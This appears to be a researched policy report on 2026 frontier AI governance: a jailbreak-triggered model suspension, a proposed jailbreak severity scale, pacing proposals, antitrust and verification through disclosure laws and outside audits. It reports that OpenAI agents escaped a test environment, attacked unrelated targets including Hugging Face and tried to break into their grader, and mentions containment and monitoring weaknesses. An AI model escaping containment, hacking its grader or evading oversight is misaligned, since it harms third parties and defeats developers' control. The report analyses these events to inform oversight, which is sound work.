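The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model by collecting its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The military-intelligence rule also fits poorly, because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from everywhere, including close allies.

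So the order looks legally weak as applied to ordinary users and stronger as applied to employees who handle the weights. No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the case ended after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### What the order lacked as a safety procedure

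Even if the order was lawful, it was badly suited to the danger. American criminals could have used the jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, and both lost access to the model only because Anthropic could not tell them apart. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that the jailbreak was supposed to unlock. Rival models that could reportedly find the same flaws stayed on sale.

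The government published no reasons and named no standard of proof. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but nobody told it what would persuade officials to grant one. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, requested the factual basis for the order, the criteria for lifting it, and the name of whoever would decide, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the law's requirements for public notice and consultation between agencies. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the consultation that licences do. The letter that ended the controls included no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal if the department brought them back.

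Still, the government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, months of consultation would have been absurd. Congress also had not passed a law for withdrawing unsafe models, though Amodei had proposed one days earlier.

Regulators of aircraft and drugs can withdraw a product quickly and still follow a formal procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, three days after its second crash. When it let the aircraft fly again 20 months later, it published the required changes to software and pilot training. American drug law lets the health secretary suspend a medicine immediately if it is an imminent hazard, but the manufacturer then gets a fast hearing. In 1977 the secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug, and gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments. A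 hosted model is easier to withdraw than an aircraft or a drug because there is no physical product to ground or collect. But the evidence for withdrawing it is harder to judge, because a jailbreak report describes harm that may never happen, while aircraft and drug regulators can usually count crashes or deaths.

### How much evidence a suspension needs

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two possible triggers for withdrawing a model. A government can act when the model adds materially to what attackers can already do, or whenever it has a dangerous ability, regardless of what attackers can already do. The second trigger is easier to administer because officials don't have to know what every other model can do, but it could apply to nearly every frontier model. Hoefer thinks critics of the second trigger underrate it, because a government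 that waits for proof of added danger may act after the ability has spread.

Suppose, for illustration, that suspending Heron would do its users 5 units of harm a day, and that a serious jailbreak would do 100. Suspension is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the jailbreak is serious. If attackers could do 90% of the same harm with other models, suspension would prevent only 10 units a day, and the chance would have to be above 50%.

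A government could therefore fairly suspend a hosted model for a few days on thin evidence if it used the time to test whether other models could do the same things. A longer suspension should require better evidence. According to Anthropic, comparing the model with weaker ones took much less than 18 days, because the company had already checked Amazon's findings against GPT-5.5 on the first evening.

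### Scoring a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many kinds of target or attack it works for
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
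- discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

The sum gives a level from 0 (none) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the level given by the sum, for example if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

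Suppose a researcher spends weeks finding a jailbreak that gets Heron to write working attacks on several kinds of office software. The jailbreak would speed up an expert considerably, but it needs several attempts, and the researcher has told only the developer about it. For simplicity, assume each criterion runs from 0 to 4 points and every four points make one level, so 5 to 8 points is medium and 9 to 12 is high.

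| Criterion | When the researcher reports it | After someone posts it online | After an open-weight model can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 1 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Level | Medium (2) | High (3) | None (0) |

The jailbreak is the same in all three columns, but its level rises when more people can use it and falls to zero when they no longer need it.

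A common scale would have given the two sides in June something definite to argue about. But it includes Hoefer's first trigger, which was also Anthropic's defence. By the company's own tests, Amazon's finding added no capability, so it would have scored 0. Someone other than the developer should therefore assign the score, or at least check the capability gain, because everything else depends on it. The draft also doesn't specify a level at which a model should be taken offline. A government could add one, perhaps requiring a new filter at medium, suspension of the affected function at high and withdrawal of the whole model at critical.

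### Copies and dependent users

A government can't recall published weights, although it could deter casual users by telling websites to delete the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. The newsletter writer adakonig argues in *The Wrong Lever* that the June shutdown pushed customers toward open-weight models, including Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released soon afterwards. Nobody can tell from one shutdown how many customers moved because of it.

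Withdrawing a hosted model also hurts people who did nothing wrong. According to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Legion said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Legion had used the model for three days at most, and the claim would have been more convincing from a business that had built its product around the model for a year. Network defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, while attackers kept whatever tools they already had. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that some companies may have to search their own software to find which tools call a withdrawn model automatically.

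Contracts rarely cover such a loss. Spencer Fane observes that 18 days is longer than the brief outages for which customers usually get credits, but shorter than the outage that might let them cancel. It advises customers to negotiate for prompt notice, help in moving to another model and lower fees during a suspension. Developers can reduce the damage by keeping an older model ready to take over, and regulators can reduce it by giving hospitals and utilities time to switch when the danger allows it. Without such preparation, officials may hesitate to withdraw a model that essential services depend on, even when the evidence against it is good.

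## Agreed limits on the speed of development

Recalling Heron achieves little if a stronger successor is ready before anyone understands what went wrong. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping development. A pause stops an activity, such as training above a certain scale, until a set date or until a condition is met.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes pacing as ensuring that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. Amodei does not want to halt training. In practice, pacing and pausing overlap, since a company that must wait 90 days before using each new model in research is repeatedly pausing one activity. But supporters of pacing expect more capable models to keep arriving, only later, while many supporters of a pause would accept a very long one.

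### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The AI models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that spending one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In Bostrom's models, too, a pause late in development is often the best option. Amodei also wants to give the public time to decide how people should use AI.

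Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman telling a podcast that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

Some software repairs take only weeks, but nobody knows how long alignment research will take. And the extra time helps only if people use it for safety work. According to Parekh, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. Outsiders could check a transfer like this more easily than a general promise to be careful.

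### What changed in 2026

One of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss also show a sharp acceleration, though it began in February and the figures do not show its cause. Models still cannot build their successors without human help, but Amodei thinks they could soon, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

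Amodei's other reason is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. He writes that they worked together, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

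That last claim is a forecast, and the incident supports a narrower conclusion. OpenAI's containment failed, and better containment might have prevented the attack without slowing anyone down. Amodei replies that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If several companies failed to contain their existing models, it is reasonable to require them to show better containment before they build stronger ones. This is a better argument for safety conditions on further progress than for a fixed speed.

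### The staff petition

The first prominent proposal of the year was "Pacing the Frontier", a July petition by employees of AI companies. Its central claim was that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and their petition doesn't specify a speed, a trigger or an authority to make the decision. Fortune calls its wording careful and slightly vague. That wording probably helped attract people who disagree about whether a slowdown is needed yet. Some signatories went much further individually. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and said that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive.

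### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September. He proposed that:

- every frontier company give embedded evaluators continuing access
- companies in democratic countries agree, with government support, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance

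Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second step is the actual limit on speed, but Amodei did not propose a rate or a way to measure one.

Altman also backed pacing. He accepted that it would have a downside but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). By Parekh's account, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, disagreed, and President Trump rejected the idea.

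### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Despite its name, the Accord covers today's frontier models as well as any future system that exceeds human ability, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

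The companies agreed that developers should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

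The executives also promised to meet regularly to set standards. None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, because a company could satisfy the Accord's third layer by hiring an auditor for occasional visits. The Accord could still help a future pacing agreement, since rivals cannot trust each other's limits without working controls and outside checks. But it does not specify what happens if a company carries on after an auditor finds that its controls have failed.

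### Five principles for legislation

Amodei (2026) set out a more detailed plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes a law with five elements, which Parekh summarises. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training. Evaluators would also work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. They could not train or deploy a model beyond capability thresholds set by law without matching gains in safety and security.

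Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This position is considerably stricter than the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress weeks earlier.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei considered two ways to slow development. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block training and deployment until safeguards catch up. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company that finished its safeguards early could proceed with training and deployment sooner, whereas a computing cap would hold back careful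 and careless companies equally. The cap would be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips but would have to argue about whether a safeguard is good enough. Amodei suggests that a new law could give that judgement to the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### What a waiting period would do

Amodei recommends a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days. For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the model immediately.

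A waiting period between models matters more as AI research gets faster. Suppose a developer needs 160 days to build its next model, and each new model does research twice as fast as the one before, so the five after it take 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 days. The table shows the effect of adding a waiting period before work on each model, assuming that no other capabilities research continues during the wait.

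| Waiting period | Time for all six models | Time for the sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 315 days | 5 days |
| 14 days | 399 days | 19 days |
| 60 days | 675 days | 65 days |
| 90 days | 855 days | 95 days |

The 14-day wait lengthens work on the first model by less than a tenth but makes the sixth take almost four times as long as it otherwise would. This is the best argument for even a short wait. It adds little delay while people do most of the research, but later prevents one model from following another within days.

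Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also imagines six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, and finds a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. In the table, that wait adds 84 days in total, far less than the one or two years Amodei hopes for. A 90-day wait per generation would add nearly a year and a half.

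The delay from Anthropic's rule would be shorter than the figure in the table, because staff can continue their research with the previous model. If the new model works twice as fast, using the old one for 14 days sets the company back by seven days.

A law would also have to define "significantly more capable", or a developer could avoid the waiting period by releasing a series of small improvements. Separating safety research from capability research would be even harder. For example, an engineer who uses the new model to find faults in the company's training code makes the next model safer and probably more capable.

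### OpenAI's movable limits

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's proposal. They argue that AI should give people more power over their lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, the limits can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each threshold.

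According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI does not propose a level for that threshold or say who would check compliance or punish a breach. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should ultimately exceed human intelligence.

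The Canadian education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that a limit that can always rise is not a permanent ceiling, but it could still hold developers back for years if they could not show that their safeguards worked. Its effect would depend on who judged the evidence. If OpenAI judged its own evidence, the limit would add little to the promises in the company's existing safety framework.

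Amodei's waiting period starts whenever a significantly better model appears, whatever its level, so it slows development without requiring agreement on what is dangerous. Altman and Brockman's limit allows development at any speed up to a threshold, then stops it until the developer has shown that its safeguards are sufficient. Amodei's fifth principle is similar to their limit, but he wants legislation, while they appeal first to other developers.

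| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff petition | Nothing yet | Governments, once they have the tools | The speed and the trigger |
| Amodei's three steps | The rate of "unchecked" progress | Companies and governments together | The rate and how to measure it |
| White House Accord | No limit on speed | Companies, their auditors and their boards | The consequence of a failed audit |
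| Amodei's five principles | Use of new models in AI research; progress without matching safeguards | A federal body, under a new law | The thresholds and the standard of proof |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI exceeds human ability | Unspecified | The first limit, the inspector and the penalty |

### What companies have done alone

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live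 internet access.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work and survive. Constantin quotes OpenAI's statement that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though the company did not give a figure. But that pause lasted only 11 days and followed a failure in OpenAI's own systems, and the company decided when to resume. It was closer to a halt for repairs than to pacing, so it is poor evidence that a company would slow down for months while its products seemed to be working.

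At a staff meeting in early September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement looked difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

Anthropic's delay is closer to pacing because no incident caused it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve alignment and better protect the weights. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Amodei considers six weeks a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

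During a delay to pretraining, Anthropic could still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Amodei also describes the measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if a rival pulled ahead.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally capable companies, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for a company.

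| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred to pace and get 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement can change the result if somebody enforces it. Let d be the chance of detecting a company that races, and F the penalty. Racing against a company that paces is now worth 4 − dF on average, so A does better by pacing if

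3 > 4 − dF, or dF > 1.

If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 − dF by racing, which leads to the same condition, dF > 1. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty has to be above 4, more than a lone racer gains in total. With a 90% chance, a penalty of 1.2 is enough. Inspectors will also sometimes penalise a company that is pacing. If the probability of this is f, the condition becomes (d − f)F > 1. At d = 50%, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the necessary penalty from 2 to 2.5.

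The game leaves out the danger of racing, which is the reason for pacing. Suppose that if either company races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would lower each one's payoff by 15. Each company's expected payoff then falls by 1.5 unless both pace. A lone racer now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both paced. But if B races, A gets −1.5 by pacing and −0.5 by racing, so A should race too. Each company now wants to pace if it trusts the other to pace, and to race if it doesn't.

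Some developers talk as if they are in this second game. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. If companies mean this, they mainly need proof of what the others are doing, and heavy penalties matter less. If a company privately thinks the danger is small, it is still in the first game and will break an unenforced agreement. Outsiders cannot tell from a company's essays which of these is true.

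The game also has only one round, while real companies compete again with each new model. A company that cheats on one model can expect its rival to race on the next. If a company gets 4 by cheating now and both companies get 1 in every later round, pacing is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one third. Recursive self-improvement weakens this deterrent, because a company that expects a single lead to be decisive need not worry about later rounds.

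Adding companies makes an agreement more likely to fail. If each of the six that signed the Accord had an independent 90% chance of keeping a limit, the chance that all six would keep it would be 53%. The model also includes only the developers. A disaster would mostly harm people who own no part of either company, so developers may choose to race even when this is bad for society.

### Antitrust law

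American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who sue over such an agreement and win can recover three times their losses. If rival developers agreed to delay their next models, their customers would wait longer for better products, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

Chatbot subscribers brought a case of this kind on 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's first essay. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Public support alone looks like weak evidence. Companies may generally lobby the government together for a law, even one that would limit competition, and similar statements by several executives do not prove a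 deal. A private meeting to fix release dates would be far riskier legally.

Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust liability if they agree to limit the speed of AI development. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Informal approval from officials is not a reliable defence either, since the Court rejected that defence from oil companies in 1940. The White House Accord therefore gives its signatories no immunity if they discuss how fast each will develop AI at their regular meetings.

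Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may discourage companies from testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when doing so is clearly beneficial. Companies can do much of this work without coordinating prices or release dates, and Altman is right that they can start now. A coordinated pause restricts the product itself, and the Lawfare article describes it as the most acute form of the antitrust problem.

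Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Justice Department can already give companies a written opinion on a planned arrangement. Such an opinion could settle whether they may share incident reports, but it would be a weak basis for an agreed speed limit because customers could still sue.

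A law imposing the limit would largely remove the difficulty, since each company would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with its rivals. Amodei's November plan is therefore legally safer than Altman and Brockman's appeal for developers to agree among themselves, but it needs Congress to act. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has called AI regulation a top priority, though Trump can veto their bills.

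### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that companies asking for limits want to hold back their competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made this charge against Amodei's June call for regulation, citing his large financial stake in the outcome. His September essay gives the suspicion some support, since he promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

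The charge fits some parts of his plan better than others. A waiting period that applies only at the frontier slows the leader first. An exempt rival three months behind could close most of the gap during a single 90-day wait. Capability thresholds are more likely to favour established companies, which have large safety teams and will probably help write the standards. A newcomer that reached the threshold without such a team would have to stop there, while the leaders kept their customers and revenue.

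A simpler complaint is that these companies could slow down today. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the companies driving it. The game explains why a company might sincerely want a limit and still refuse to adopt it alone. But that excuse is weaker for small steps, as Anthropic's delay shows. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the day it announced the delay, which at least suggests that investors did not think the delay would ruin the company.

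### Would rivals abroad catch up?

Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The extra one or two years he hopes for would use up all of it, unless something slowed Chinese developers as well.

Amodei's answer is to combine pacing with tighter controls on exports to China, and he supports three bills for this purpose. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument is convincing for a delay of weeks, but a delay of years would require much more effective export controls or an agreement with China. Parekh observes that Huang has opposed Amodei all year on both China and open-source AI. NVIDIA would lose sales under stricter controls. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced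 the Accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Is pacing enough?

People who favour a full halt, such as Häggström, think pacing accepts too much risk. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's September plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 km/h after seeing the 14-day wait.

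If developers cannot see the danger coming and learn nothing on the way, slowing development only delays it. Amodei thinks developers will learn to recognize the danger by studying current models, so a slower pace gives them more information before they reach it. If alignment turns out to be close to impossible, the extra time will not help unless developers are also willing to stop.

Mowshowitz has a related objection to what Amodei calls Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of trying to lead the industry so that others copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's lead also pushes others to develop superintelligence sooner, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic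 would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not describe what evidence would convince it.

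## Checking that developers keep the rules

A pacing agreement holds only if companies expect cheating to be detected, and other rules on frontier models depend on detection too. Verification means the methods outsiders use to check whether a developer or state is keeping a rule. The weakest methods rely on what a company reports about itself. Stronger ones let outsiders read its records, work in its offices or count its chips.

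Suppose Heron's developer has promised to wait 60 days before using Heron to build its successor. A published report would contain only the company's own statement that it had waited. An auditor could ask for the logs. An evaluator based in the building could ask engineers informally what they had been using Heron for. Records of chip use might show that a large job began on day 20, but not what it was for.

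### What companies publish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed documents of its kind. It makes numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and then gives the evidence and limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the argument.

Such reports can contain unwelcome news. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of all 186 pages, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological filters. But readers can't see what a company has left out, and the company chooses its own standard. Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Readers can't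 easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it was poorly defined or because a model was about to cross it.

Developers also publish metrics, such as the loss curves and capability scores that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026. Outsiders can check a released model's capability score by running their own tests, as Epoch AI does, but they can't check a loss that OpenAI measured on its own private code, or any score for a model that nobody outside the company can use. Publishing metrics takes only some staff time and may reveal some secrets, but it proves little unless someone can punish a false statement.

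### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes much of this disclosure compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Legislators risk acting too early or too late, so SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and officials get some means of checking.

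Every developer above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report with each new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
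- give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may redact trade secrets from published documents, but must generally describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about ten minutes, so the fear of being caught lying is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

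Industry lobbying shaped the final text. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. Late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower protections to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer on another team who discovered a concealed accident would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and a contractor might have no protection.

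Whistleblowers are the easiest way to learn what a company has left out of its reports. But they see only part of what the company does and risk their careers by reporting it, so a regulator can't count on one coming forward.

### The law's first year

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but SB 53 did not cover the incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical incident depends mostly on death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone can therefore fall outside the definition.

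This is the wrong threshold for a law intended to gather evidence, because near misses are more common than disasters and regulators can learn from them before anyone dies. Even OpenAI asked California in August to amend the law and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

California has since passed two laws that could strengthen checks on developers. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), announced on 18 November, recommends going much further, with state-set safety standards, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency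 shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January.

New York and Illinois have enacted laws with similar duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step, but want better information on serious incidents and a stronger system of outside assessment. They also show that much depends on officials' decisions, such as how detailed a framework has to be and which incident reports deserve attention first. One of the study's authors has since joined Anthropic, another works for the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. They know the subject well but are hardly impartial.

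It is too early to say whether the law has made any model safer. The state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027, and the definition of an incident is so narrow that a low count would be weak evidence of safety.

### Three outside reviews of Anthropic

Auditors can test a company's claims instead of just reading them. How much they learn depends on their access, as three reviews by the nonprofit evaluator METR show.

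In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey with vague questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed had it relied only on Anthropic's evidence. An auditor who can run independent tests is therefore much more useful than one who can only review the company's evidence.

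The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

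If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great damage, the next model needs a new safety argument. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find flaws in its reasoning but has little chance of finding a fact that its staff left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review. It made no redactions, but when a company has a veto, the public can't know whether the published reviews are typical.

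METR had much better access for the November review, in which it tried to measure whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

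On the main measure, Anthropic's capability index, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

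The acceleration is probably real, but its size is too uncertain for some regulatory purposes. If a law imposed limits once progress reached twice its earlier speed, Anthropic and a regulator could each cite these figures in their own favour. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. METR's public verdict is credible, but nobody else can recheck it without that evidence.

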